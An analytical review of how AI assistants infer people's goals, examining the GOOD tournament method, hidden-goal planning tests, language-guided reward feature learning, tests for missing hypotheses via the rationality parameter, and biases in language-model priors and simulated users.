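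The win rates add up to 1.5, and they are the same whether A is nearly certain or barely ahead. They show the order of the candidates but not how much more likely one is than another, and the earlier decision about whether to buy yoghurt depends on those differences.

The variance is also misleading, because it falls as GOOD makes more comparisons, whether or not the shopper has said anything new. The pseudocode doesn't reset the points between rounds, so they seem to accumulate. Since every comparison uses the whole transcript, one early remark can earn a list points repeatedly, and the variance could become low on the evidence of that remark alone.

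GOOD can still find a goal that is split into several wordings, but it may discard a plausible alternative. In the earlier example, the dairy goal has a probability of 0.6, spread over four wordings, and "wants the healthiest" has 0.4. If GOOD compares every pair once, each dairy wording beats the health goal and ties with the other three, for a win rate of 0.86, so all four pass the threshold. But the health goal loses four times and collects eight points of losses. GOOD removes lists at five, so it would discard the health goal despite its 40% chance of being right.

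Unlike Bayes' rule on a fixed list, the tournament can reject every listed goal. When two lists are both implausible, the judge can mark both down, and the placeholder can beat either. But as with the Unspecified Goal, a wrong goal that fits fairly well can still go undetected.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions from a public dataset, none of which were about anyone's goals. In one condition, the candidates were 20 rephrasings of the five options, as in the test of the earlier GOOD, so the right answer was always among them. In the other, a language model generated ten candidates from the question alone. The table gives the average percentage correct over three runs.

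| Method | Right answer among the candidates | Candidates generated |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 100 | 33 |
| Pick the most likely, GPT-5.4 mini | 59 | 32 |
| Pick the most likely, GPT-4.1 mini | 63 | 34 |
| State a distribution, GPT-5.4 mini | 61 | 27 |
| State a distribution, GPT-4.1 mini | 56 | 33 |
| Answer the question directly | | 37 |
| Answer from a summary of the question | | 33 |

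The perfect score is impressive next to 56% to 63%, but there were only 30 questions, and a method that is right 90% of the time would answer all 30 correctly about once in 24 attempts. Pairwise comparison also used far more computation. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, and even GOOD's usual sample of 30% would take 57 calls, while direct prompting takes one. It would be fairer to ask the direct question 57 times, with the candidates in a different order each time, and take a vote. That would show how much of the gain comes from comparing pairs and how much from asking repeatedly.

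When the model had to generate the candidates, the advantage disappeared. The highest and lowest scores, 37% and 27%, correspond to 11 and 8 questions out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A ranking method can choose the right answer only if it is among the candidates, so if pairwise comparison was still perfect, the ten candidates included the right answer for only a third of the questions.

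The coverage formula gives a third if the ten draws are independent and each has a 4% chance of producing the right answer. In that case, more draws would help a lot. It seems more likely that the model almost always found the answer to some questions and almost never to others, so a longer list would help much less.

The scores with direct prompts also suggest that coverage was the main limit. If the model had picked the right answer 60% of the time when it was available, and it was available for a third of the questions, the score would have been 20%, but the actual scores were 27% to 34%. Presumably, when the model could generate the right answer, it could also easily pick it out from its other attempts.

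The 33% may not carry over to shoppers. Some multiple-choice questions have no single answer once the options are removed, so the test may have been unfairly hard. A shopper also gives more clues as the conversation goes on, while the test provided nothing beyond the original question. But I expect that with goals too, better ranking generally helps little when the true goal is seldom proposed.

### Shopping, household and coding tasks

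In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini again played the people and also worded the assistant's questions. The ten shoppers included a vegan who wanted carrot cake with cashew frosting and someone who chose food by tarot readings. Ten more profiles described people with a household robot in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. One of them wanted a tidy desk, and another liked things spread out. Another ten people asked for Python functions, sometimes in a particular style, such as with a wordy comment on every line. Five others each brought a bug in an existing program, which a developer could fix in under 15 minutes by changing one file.

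Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with two assistants that keep no list of goals. The Full Context baseline acts on the whole transcript, and the Summary Context baseline acts on a summary of it. Both baselines used GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning effort. GOOD ran in seven configurations, three with the tournament and four with the simple prompt. None of them planned its actions with a stronger model than the baselines used.

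The abstract of *Open-Universe Assistance Games* reported that GOOD outperformed a baseline without goal tracking. The revised, more cautious claim is that in every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or exceeded the baselines on the final cart, actions or code. The gaps were larger for the robot and for coding than for groceries, where many carts would suit the same person. But trying seven configurations against two baselines favours GOOD. If all nine were equally good and differed only by luck, one of the seven would come top 78% of the time.

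GOOD cost slightly more per round and usually took more rounds, so its total cost was higher. The extra rounds also complicate the comparison, because Full Context usually had the shortest interactions and so had less chance to learn what the person wanted. Tracking goals may well have led GOOD to keep asking questions, but an instruction to ask more questions might have had the same effect without a list of goals.

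The simulated people were also easier to work with than real ones. Their instructions told them to reveal their preferences slowly, to announce when they had finished with a topic, and to declare when the basket was complete. Each profile stayed the same throughout the conversation, so the experiments tested whether GOOD could discover goals that nobody had listed, but not whether it could follow someone who changed their mind, which is the case that required the new game.

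### How the judges scored the results

Language models did the scoring in the main experiments. To check the models' scores, Ma and colleagues had people rate some of the shopping results and four of the robot profiles, in a smaller set of runs with GPT-4.1 mini. The raters read the profiles and judged the results, but did not use the assistant. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

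| Task and measure | Rater | Full Context | GOOD, tournament | GOOD, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, final cart | People | 65 | 75 | 77 |
| | Language model | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| Robot, actions | People | 44 | 63 | 62 |
| | Language model | 29 | 76 | 48 |
| Shopping, conversation | People | 69 | 76 | 72 |
| | Language model | 77 | 79 | 80 |
| Robot, conversation | People | 67 | 87 | 89 |
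| | Language model | 85 | 89 | 87 |

People rated both versions of GOOD above Full Context on every measure, often by a wide margin. These ratings are the paper's best evidence for keeping an explicit list of goals, and stronger evidence than the human ratings of the earlier GOOD, which showed no significant advantage over using the transcript alone.

People's ratings give little evidence that the tournament is better than the simple prompt. They scored it within four points of the simple prompt on every measure, and sometimes below it, while the language model scored it 28 points higher on the robot's actions. People and the language model both ranked Full Context last, but in both domains they disagreed about which version of GOOD was better. This contradicts the paper's statement that they ranked the conversations in the same order.

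Ma and colleagues also report that scores from the two kinds of rater had a correlation of 0.99 for the carts and 0.85 for the robot's actions. One can reproduce both figures from the three averages in each case. Three unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation of 0.85 or more nearly a fifth of the time, so the robot figure in particular is weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

The main shopping experiment also used a different scoring scheme from the one that people checked. The experiment's scheme gives 40% of the marks for required ingredients, 20% for useful ones, 10% for extras and 30% for avoiding forbidden items. A single forbidden item lowers the score for that last part from 10 to 3. If the assistant bought everything for the vegan carrot cake but also added butter, despite the shopper's dairy allergy, the cart would still score 8 out of 10. The scheme also includes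 requirements that the shopper never had. One shopper is allergic only to gluten, but his cart loses marks for nuts and soy. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant found the shopper's goals, or that the cart is safe.

GOOD's largest advantage was in interpretability, meaning how easily a judge could trace each action to the goals behind it. Ma and colleagues instructed the judge to treat missing goal reasoning as a failure, and the baselines display none. They acknowledge that the gap is expected by design. A visible list of goals also doesn't prove that the list determined GOOD's actions, because the planner reads the transcript as well. One could test this by deleting "no dairy" from the list, leaving the transcript unchanged, and checking whether butter appears in the cart. Ma and colleagues propose a related future study in which people would correct the assistant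 by editing its goals.

Such corrections would be more useful if they lasted. ToM-SWE, a coding assistant that Ma and colleagues cite, keeps a summary of a programmer's preferences between sessions. GOOD starts every conversation with only the placeholder, and it clears its list if the conversation exceeds the model's context. GOOD should drop the cake for 12 by next week, but the shopper would also have to mention the allergy again.

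## Whether a wider hypothesis space contains the right goal

If the shopper doesn't mention the allergy next week, the assistant has to infer it again, and it can fail in four ways. Calling them all "misspecification" can obscure their differences, and each needs its own remedy.

The assistant may be unable to express the shopper's goal of avoiding dairy, for example if its fixed list of features leaves out dairy. It may be able to express the goal but never propose it, because the language model only suggests other reasons for buying oat milk. It may propose the goal but score it badly, for example by treating a cheese bought for a friend as almost conclusive evidence that the shopper eats dairy. Or it may choose the right description of the goal but misapply it, for example by approving a biscuit that contains milk powder.

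| Failure | What a language model changes |
|---|---|
| The goal can't be expressed | Nearly removes the problem for goals that people can put into words, but not for tacit preferences |
| The goal is never proposed | Reduces the problem, though least for unusual goals |
| The goal is scored badly | Leaves the problem, and adds new errors if the model supplies the likelihoods |
| The goal is grounded wrongly | Can make the problem worse, because a sentence needs a judge and a measured feature doesn't |

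If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, the assistant acts on the right goal 66% of the time. Making every goal expressible would raise this to only 73%.

In a test where the designer knows the true goal, adding it to the list by hand helps find the fault. If the assistant then ranks that goal first and buys the right food, the fault was in the proposals, as mostly seemed to be the case in the ranking test of Ma and colleagues' GOOD. If the goal still ranks low, the scoring is at fault. If the goal ranks first but the assistant still buys the wrong food, the grounding is at fault, unless nobody can find a wording of the goal that leads it to buy the right food.

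### Goals missing from a stated plan

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can name goals that a person has not stated. In their motivating example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

The experiment used 500 formal planning problems, 100 each about stacking blocks, making sandwiches, delivering packages, directing planetary rovers and pointing satellites. In each problem, a person has two to six goals, such as having block 3 on top of block 4, but the robot receives only some of them. The person has false beliefs about the starting position and has made a plan that would achieve every goal if those beliefs were true. A language model received the rules, the real starting position, the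 person's beliefs about it, the robot's incomplete goals and the person's plan, and had to list all the person's goals.

The table gives the percentage of hidden goals that two of the models named. The columns headed "with answers" come from a second experiment, in which the model first asked questions about the person's goals.

| Problems | Gemma-4-26B | Gemma, with answers | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen, with answers |
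|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 33 | 66 | 44 | 47 |
| Sandwiches | 49 | 55 | 52 | 48 |
| Deliveries | 37 | 52 | 66 | 57 |
| Rovers | 48 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Satellites | 30 | 37 | 55 | 51 |

Without questions, Gemma gave exactly the right list of goals in 18% of problems and Qwen in 29%, averaged over the five domains. Two other models, Mistral-Small-24B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, ran out of time or context on too many problems for a full comparison. Mistral did complete the block problems, where 82% of its answers included goals the person didn't have.

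The models could have expressed all the hidden goals, because the prompt contained the vocabulary for them. The plan would achieve every goal if the person's beliefs were true, so each hidden goal must be among the facts that would then hold at the end of the plan. A short program could follow the plan and list those facts. Separating goals from side effects is harder, since a robot that puts down a block also ends up with an empty hand. Sikes and Sreedharan scored only the final answers, so a goal that a model considered and rejected counts the same as one it never considered.

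These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do much better. The problems also use formal facts like "on_b3_b4", which probably appear far less often in training data than reasons for buying oat milk. On the other hand, a shopper never provides a complete plan.

None of the models asked a question in the first experiment. That is weak evidence that they wouldn't ask a real user, because the prompt called for a final answer. In the second experiment, another language model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, received the true goals and answered the models' questions. Gemma then named more hidden goals in every domain, but Qwen named fewer in four of the five. The share of answers with added false goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. Each now gave exactly the right list in 24% of problems, which was more than before for Gemma and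 less for Qwen.

The quality of the answers probably explains part of this. DeepSeek sometimes listed all the goals outright, which left the other model little to infer, and sometimes made false statements, such as that the goals in the problem file were complete. But the result also suggests that asking a question isn't enough if the assistant handles the answer badly. False goals can cause mistakes too, since an assistant that wrongly adds "avoids gluten" to "avoids dairy" will leave out bread the shopper wants.

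### Features added during reward learning

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, used a language model to extend a list of features while a robot was learning from it. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. Learn weights for the current features from a person's demonstrations, and compute the path that the resulting reward favours.
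2. Show GPT-4o the person's path and the robot's path, and ask for one new feature that explains what the person did better.
3. Have GPT-4o write code to measure that feature, and add it to the list.
4. Learn the weights again, and stop if the robot's new path is close enough to the person's.

The comparison in the second step gives the language model a better clue than the demonstration alone. If the person's path bends around a laptop and the robot's path crosses it, distance from the laptop is an obvious candidate.

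One experiment used a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The table shows how well the learned rewards worked after the researchers moved the relevant object, on a scale from 0 (the worst available path) to 1 (the best). In the two comparison methods, GPT-4o proposed all the features at once from a description of the task, without seeing a demonstration.

| What the person cares about | ALGAE | All features at once | All features and weights at once | Random path |
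|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

ALGAE was nearly perfect on three simple mazes and the laptop task, but well short of that on the other arm tasks. Peng and colleagues write that it beat the alternatives on all features, but on distance from the person it tied with the method that also set the weights.

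GPT-4o's long lists did worse largely because they contained many irrelevant features. In a test with a real four-legged robot, it included the robot's position relative to every object in the room. Milli and colleagues had found that extra features do little harm in the long run, but they can mislead a robot that has only three demonstrations. If all three paths happen to pass far from an apple, the robot may learn to avoid apples. A wider space therefore needs more evidence, or some way of adding features only when they are needed.

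ALGAE adds features only when needed, but the test for when to stop used information that a real assistant would lack. The researchers measured the difference between the two paths using the true features, which revealed when the program's list was still inadequate. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o can often name a missing feature once something has signalled that one is missing, but not that an assistant would notice the gap itself. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the shortcut and suggest asking a person to judge the robot's behaviour instead. They didn't compare ALGAE's features with ones chosen by a designer, so the results don't show which source is better.

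*Masked IRL* uses a language model to narrow the space instead. It represents a robot arm and its surroundings as 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which of the numbers matter. The learning program then penalises any reward that changes when the other numbers change. This doesn't help someone who cares about how fast the arm moves, because speed isn't among the 19 numbers.

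The marks are a rare direct measure of grounding, because the words are correct and only have to be connected to the robot's data. With clear instructions, GPT-4o marked every number that mattered, but 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions like "Stay away", 47% of the marked numbers were irrelevant, and it missed 9% of those that mattered. The researchers then had GPT-5 clarify the vague instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. GPT-5 produced the intended instruction 76% of the time. The irrelevant share fell to about 30%, but the share missed rose slightly, to 12%.

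On demonstrations recorded with a real arm, perfect marks reduced the reward lost through bad choices of path by 59%, compared with a method that used the instruction but no marks. GPT-4o's marks reduced it by 45%, so its errors removed about a quarter of the benefit. Deleting the unmarked numbers entirely worked poorly with GPT-4o's marks. If GPT-4o wrongly leaves the laptop's position unmarked, deletion removes the true goal from the space, whereas with a penalty the demonstrations can still correct the mistake.

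### Ten choices and a coin

An assistant without access to the true features needs another way to notice that no candidate fits. Belief alone won't do it. Suppose a shopper makes ten choices between two products, and the assistant has two candidate goals with equal priors. The first gives each observed choice a probability of 0.55 and the second gives each a probability of 0.40. The ratio of their likelihoods is

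$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.40}\right)^{10} \approx 24$$

so the belief in the first candidate is 24/25, or 96%. A coin would give each choice a probability of 0.5. The first candidate explains the ten choices better than the coin by a factor of only

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.50}\right)^{10} \approx 2.6$$

The 96% reflects how poorly the rival fits the evidence. If the assistant had included the coin as a third candidate with the same prior, its belief in the first candidate would have been 70%, with 27% for the coin and 3% for the rival.

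The average probability per choice is a better guide than the total factor, because the total factor grows with the number of choices. After 50 choices at the same rate, the first candidate's total factor over the coin would be 117, but the candidate would predict the next choice no better than before.

The comparison also depends on the rationality parameter $\beta$. If the options are one unit of reward apart and $\beta$ is 0.2, the Boltzmann formula gives the better option a probability of 0.55. A candidate that gives every observed choice 0.55 therefore ranks the chosen product higher all ten times. Raising $\beta$ to 3 would give each choice a probability of 0.95 and make the ten choices about 630 times as probable as they would be under the coin. In that case, the assistant had a good candidate but underestimated the shopper's reliability. A candidate that ranks the chosen product higher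 only seven times out of ten could make the choices at most 2.3 times as probable as under the coin, whatever the value of $\beta$. The assistant should therefore find the $\beta$ at which each candidate fits best before concluding that a goal is missing.

### A robot arm that learns less from what it can't explain

Bobu and colleagues built a test on this idea. Instead of fixing $\beta$, their robot keeps a joint belief over the weights $\theta$ and $\beta$, and updates it after each demonstration $x$:

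$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(x \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

If some goal explains the demonstration well, the belief concentrates on that goal with a high $\beta$. If no goal does, the person looks almost random under all of them, and the belief spreads over the lowest values of $\beta$. The robot can report that no goal fits when the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$. Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of $\theta$ so that values of $\beta$ can be compared, and they suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set the threshold.

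They ran the test on demonstrations from their 12 participants, using 19 combinations of weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. When people kept the cup away from a laptop, which was one of the robot's features, the robot inferred the correct weights with a high $\beta$ from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of its features, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at low $\beta$, except where the path also happened to avoid the laptop.

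A third task produced something close to a false alarm. The robot did have a feature for keeping the cup near the table, defined as the total distance from the table along the path. The best path by that definition drops straight to the table and then runs just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts at the right goal, and the robot identified it clearly only after combining all 12. The hypothesis space included the right goal, and the problem was partly in how that goal was grounded. A low $\beta$ shows that something is wrong, but not which of the four failures is responsible. Bobu and colleagues add that their test can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose.

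They also adapted the method to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Computing the joint belief would take too long here, so the robot estimates $\beta$ from the efficiency of the push:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of a push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Pushing the arm straight down efficiently brings the cup closer to the table, so $\hat\beta$ is high. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the cup a little is inefficient, which suggests the person was trying to change something else.

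The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that its features explain the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then changes its weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\, p\, \Delta\Phi$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the change in the features and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The minus sign appears because these weights measure cost. An ordinary learner always uses $p = 1$, while this one hardly changes its weights when $p$ is close to zero.

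In a study with another 12 people, the arm either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and participants pushed it to correct the fault. The robot's features only sometimes included the property they were correcting. The new method ended up significantly closer to the desired path than the ordinary learner when the property was missing, but the two didn't differ significantly when it was present. Participants also reported undoing fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one.

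### From a poor fit to a new candidate

Bobu and colleagues' robot can detect that none of its hypotheses explains a person's behavior well, but it has no new ones to try. A language model can propose some. A shopping assistant could combine the robot's test with ALGAE's comparison. When even the best candidate predicts recent choices little better than chance, the assistant gives the language model the basket that candidate recommends and the basket the shopper bought, and asks what could explain the difference. If none of the new candidates fits later choices better, it asks the shopper an open question, such as "What am I getting wrong?" In the meantime, it should treat its current belief as unreliable and check with the shopper before buying anything that could do harm.

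*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for facts about a house. When a robot needs a plate and has no recorded location for one, a language model guesses a location, such as the second fridge. The robot plans a route that includes checking the guess, and it records false guesses so that the model won't repeat them. The signal for new proposals is clear in that setting because the robot can't reach its goal with the facts it has. A shopping assistant with the wrong goal can always fill a basket, so it has to rely on poor fit, which is a much noisier signal.

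### How a flexible list can fit noise

Adding candidates weakens that signal. Suppose the assistant has 20 candidates that have nothing to do with the shopper's real reasons, and each has a 50% chance of favouring the product the shopper chose in each of the ten choices. If the candidates and choices are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one candidate agrees with eight or more choices. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 62% chance that at least one agrees with all ten. The best candidate then fits the choices so well that the test does not reveal that the true goal is missing.

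A language model that writes candidates after reading the choices can do this with far fewer attempts. It might propose "avoids dairy except when it's on offer", adding an exception for each purchase that didn't fit. In expressive spaces, some hypothesis may explain almost any single input, which Bobu and colleagues call a fundamental problem for their test. Even a perfect fit to the recorded behaviour can mislead, as it did with the program Sapora and colleagues found for opening a matching door.

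One defence is to compare the coin with the average candidate instead of the best. Ten two-way choices have 1,024 possible outcomes. If the list had one candidate for each outcome, all with equal priors, one of them would always fit perfectly, but the average probability assigned to the observed choices would be 1/1,024, the same as the coin's. This comparison works only if the list was fixed before the choices were made. If a language model has already seen the choices, most of its candidates will fit them, and the average, like the maximum, will be high because the candidates were selected using the choices they are scored on.

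The assistant can avoid this problem by testing candidates on choices that the language model hasn't seen. A candidate unrelated to the shopper's reasons has only a 5% chance of agreeing with eight or more of the next ten choices, however well it fitted the first ten. The assistant has to wait for those choices, and they need to differ from the earlier ones. A choice between oat biscuits with butter and wheat crackers without it would distinguish "likes oats" from "avoids dairy", and a shopper who refused both would give the assistant a reason to look for a third goal.

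## Which assumptions about people the language model brings with it

A shopper who refuses both oat biscuits and wheat crackers may have a goal that isn't on the assistant's list, or may not want a snack. To choose between these explanations, the assistant needs assumptions about what people want and how they act on it. When a language model proposes and scores the goals, most of those assumptions come from its training.

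A biased prior makes the assistant assign too much probability to some goals and too little to others, while a biased likelihood makes it mispredict what a person with a given goal would do. Further evidence from the shopper tends to correct a biased prior but not a biased likelihood.

### What more evidence can correct

Suppose a shopper's true goal is "avoids dairy", but it starts at odds of 1 to 20 against its rival, and each answer the shopper gives is three times as probable under the true goal as under the rival. Three answers multiply the odds by 27, which puts the true goal ahead at 27 to 20. If the odds started at 1 to 1,000, it would take seven answers. A biased prior therefore means the shopper has to answer more questions. It does lasting harm if the shopper leaves too early, or if the true goal is never on the list of candidates.

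Suppose two choices favour "wants the healthiest" and one favours "wants the cheapest", with the options one unit of reward apart each time. Under the Boltzmann formula with rationality parameter $\beta$, each choice multiplies the odds of the goal it favours by $e^\beta$, so two opposing choices cancel. Starting from even odds, the belief in "wants the healthiest" is 73% if $\beta$ is 1 and 98% if it is 4. If shoppers are as erratic as a $\beta$ of 1 implies, an assistant that uses 4 will be wrong in 27% of such cases while estimating a 2% chance of error. A fourth choice won't reveal the mistake, because the assistant interprets it with the same $\beta$.

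The true goal would still win in the long run in that example, since $\beta$ changes the size of each step and not its direction. Errors about the direction are worse. Suppose an assistant expects health-minded shoppers to pick the healthier product 90% of the time and bargain hunters to pick it 10% of the time. It is right about bargain hunters, but special offers tempt health-minded shoppers so often that they pick the healthier product only 40% of the time. One of them makes ten choices, four healthy and six cheap. With the correct probabilities, the odds are

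$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.1}\right)^4 \left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^6 \approx 22$$

to 1 that the shopper wants the healthiest. With the assistant's probabilities, they are 81 to 1 that the shopper wants the cheapest. Another ten choices in the same proportions would raise the wrong odds to 6,561 to 1.

### Which goals the model expects

Research on the prior began with opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) used them to compare the opinions that language models express with those of different groups of people. It found that some models trained on human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. One such model, text-davinci-003, expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

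For goal inference, that concentration may matter more than the political lean. If 40% of people hold the minority view, odds of 2 to 3 are a fair starting point, and a single answer that is three times as likely under that view makes it the more probable one. A model that gives the view a 1% chance starts at odds of 1 to 99 and needs five such answers to reach the same conclusion.

A larger and more recent test used "digital twins", language models that receive one person's data and answer questions as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. Each twin was built on GPT-4.1 and received its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The table compares the twins with versions that had less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error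 as a fraction of the scale, and the correlation measures how well a method distinguishes one person from another.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding a person's 500 answers made the twins' predictions barely more accurate than using demographic facts alone. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Each twin's answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Peng, Gui and colleagues describe the underlying model as a prior that keeps too much weight.

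That reading is plausible, but an ideal predictor could produce some of the same results. If people's earlier answers reveal little about a new question, the best guess for each person is close to the average, so good guesses vary less than people do and lie nearer to the average than to most people's answers. The study still gives reason for caution about relying on a language model to correct its own prior. Three answers outweigh odds of 1 to 20 when a program applies Bayes' rule, but they may not when a model reads a long file about someone. Other base models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a GPT-4.1 trained further on the 500 questions, did no better overall, and the highest correlation for any version was 0.23.

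The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A shopping assistant with the same differences in accuracy would probably infer the goals of a well-paid graduate sooner than those of someone on a low income. On some questions, the twins' answers also differed from those of their human counterparts in a consistent direction, such as by expressing more trust in people, more belief that people are fair, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare.

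Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose measuring the value of such a prior as an equivalent sample size, the amount of data on the task that an ordinary statistical model would need to predict as well as the language model. Using a long-running American survey of household finances, they found that this sample size was substantial for some economic variables and much smaller for others. A designer therefore can't assume that a model with a good prior about income, for example, has a good one about diet.

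### Inferring goals from a name or an accent

A demographic fact can be legitimate evidence. If one group avoids dairy more often than another, a good prior reflects the difference. Using that difference becomes stereotyping when the assistant exaggerates it or keeps relying on it after the shopper's own choices have provided better evidence.

The size of the bias seems to depend on how the assistant learns the user's group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that highly explicit cues, such as a statement of the user's group, led to stronger bias than implicit ones. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in questions about healthcare, salaries and the law, and found that the conclusion about bias depended on the cue. Testing a shopping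 assistant by adding "the user is a Black man" to the prompt may therefore measure behavior that rarely occurs in use, when the assistant sees only a name and a list of purchases.

There is also evidence that models sometimes ignore such cues. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models with speech input could identify a speaker's gender accurately but made little use of it when choosing an answer. When age mattered, speech shifted their answers towards those suited to a child, and no model adapted to both children and adults from the voice alone. So a model can have a wrong default without stereotyping the speaker, and a shopping assistant of this kind might choose children's yoghurt for an adult.

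### People as a language model plays them

The role-play likelihoods in the first version of GOOD are only as good as the model's imitation of a person with a given goal.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues tested this with 24 simulated users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026). They took 5,000 real conversations between people and an AI system about coding, and another 5,000 about writing. A language model extracted the person's goal from each conversation, and every simulator then pursued that goal in a conversation of its own. Because the simulators were given the goals, the comparison mostly measures how people act on their goals, so it bears on the likelihood more than on the prior.

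A language model described how each real or simulated user made requests, responded, gave background and phrased things. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. The table shows the divergence from the real users, which is zero when the two distributions match.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
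| Other real users with similar goals | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Even the best simulators differed greatly from the real users, and models from the same family were usually the most alike. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reproduce the terse, businesslike manner of many real users and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customer service users volunteered their details at once and seldom lost patience. AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The tests of BED-LLM, REVOIR and GOOD on simulated people may therefore somewhat overstate how well these methods work with real people.

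If a language model overestimates how often people volunteer information, the assistant will also infer too much from silence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shopper is allergic to dairy, and the shopper's first message doesn't mention an allergy. If half of allergic shoppers would have mentioned it, the probability should fall to 5.3%. If the assistant relies on a language model's estimate that 90% would have, the probability falls to 1.1%. With the earlier losses of 10 for buying yoghurt for an allergic shopper and 0.3 for asking a question, the assistant should ask at 5.3% but not at 1.1%, so the overestimate would lead it to skip a question it should ask.

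### Gambles and sweets

The best-known test of how language models expect people to choose uses gambles. In a typical problem, a person can take \$5 for certain or a 50% chance of \$10. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, so both options here are worth \$5. People depart from expected value in regular ways. For example, they tend to avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely and to seek it when a gain is large but improbable.

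In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict the choices people had made in 9,831 gambling problems. The table gives the correlations of the models' predictions and people's actual choices with a rule that always picks the higher expected value, and with each other.

| | With expected value | With people's choices |
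|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with written reasoning | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, with written reasoning | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no reasoning | 0.41 | 0.60 |

With reasoning, the stronger models predicted that people would nearly always take the option with the higher expected value. In a trial on 1,000 problems, the models gave the same prediction every time Liu and colleagues repeated a question, although real participants often split. This corresponds to a very high $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula. Asking for the proportion of people who would choose each option or adding demographic profiles changed the results only slightly. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to what people had chosen.

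Lowering $\beta$ wouldn't fully fix this likelihood, because some of people's departures from expected value are systematic. For example, a shopper might take a £5 voucher over a 60% chance of a £10 one because they dislike risk. An assistant that expects people to maximise expected value might conclude that the shopper needs the money today. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learn from an unusually tidy record of human thought, because editors remove many mistakes from books and articles before publication.

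The best reply to this worry comes from a second experiment in the same paper, in which the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, as a goal-inferring assistant does. The models saw 47 decisions, such as someone choosing one sweet over a bag of two others, and judged how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Psychologists had earlier asked human participants to rank the same decisions, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' ranking. When the options were electric shocks instead of sweets, so that the person was choosing the least unpleasant one, the correlation was 0.87. People evidently also interpret one another's choices as if everyone chose sensibly.

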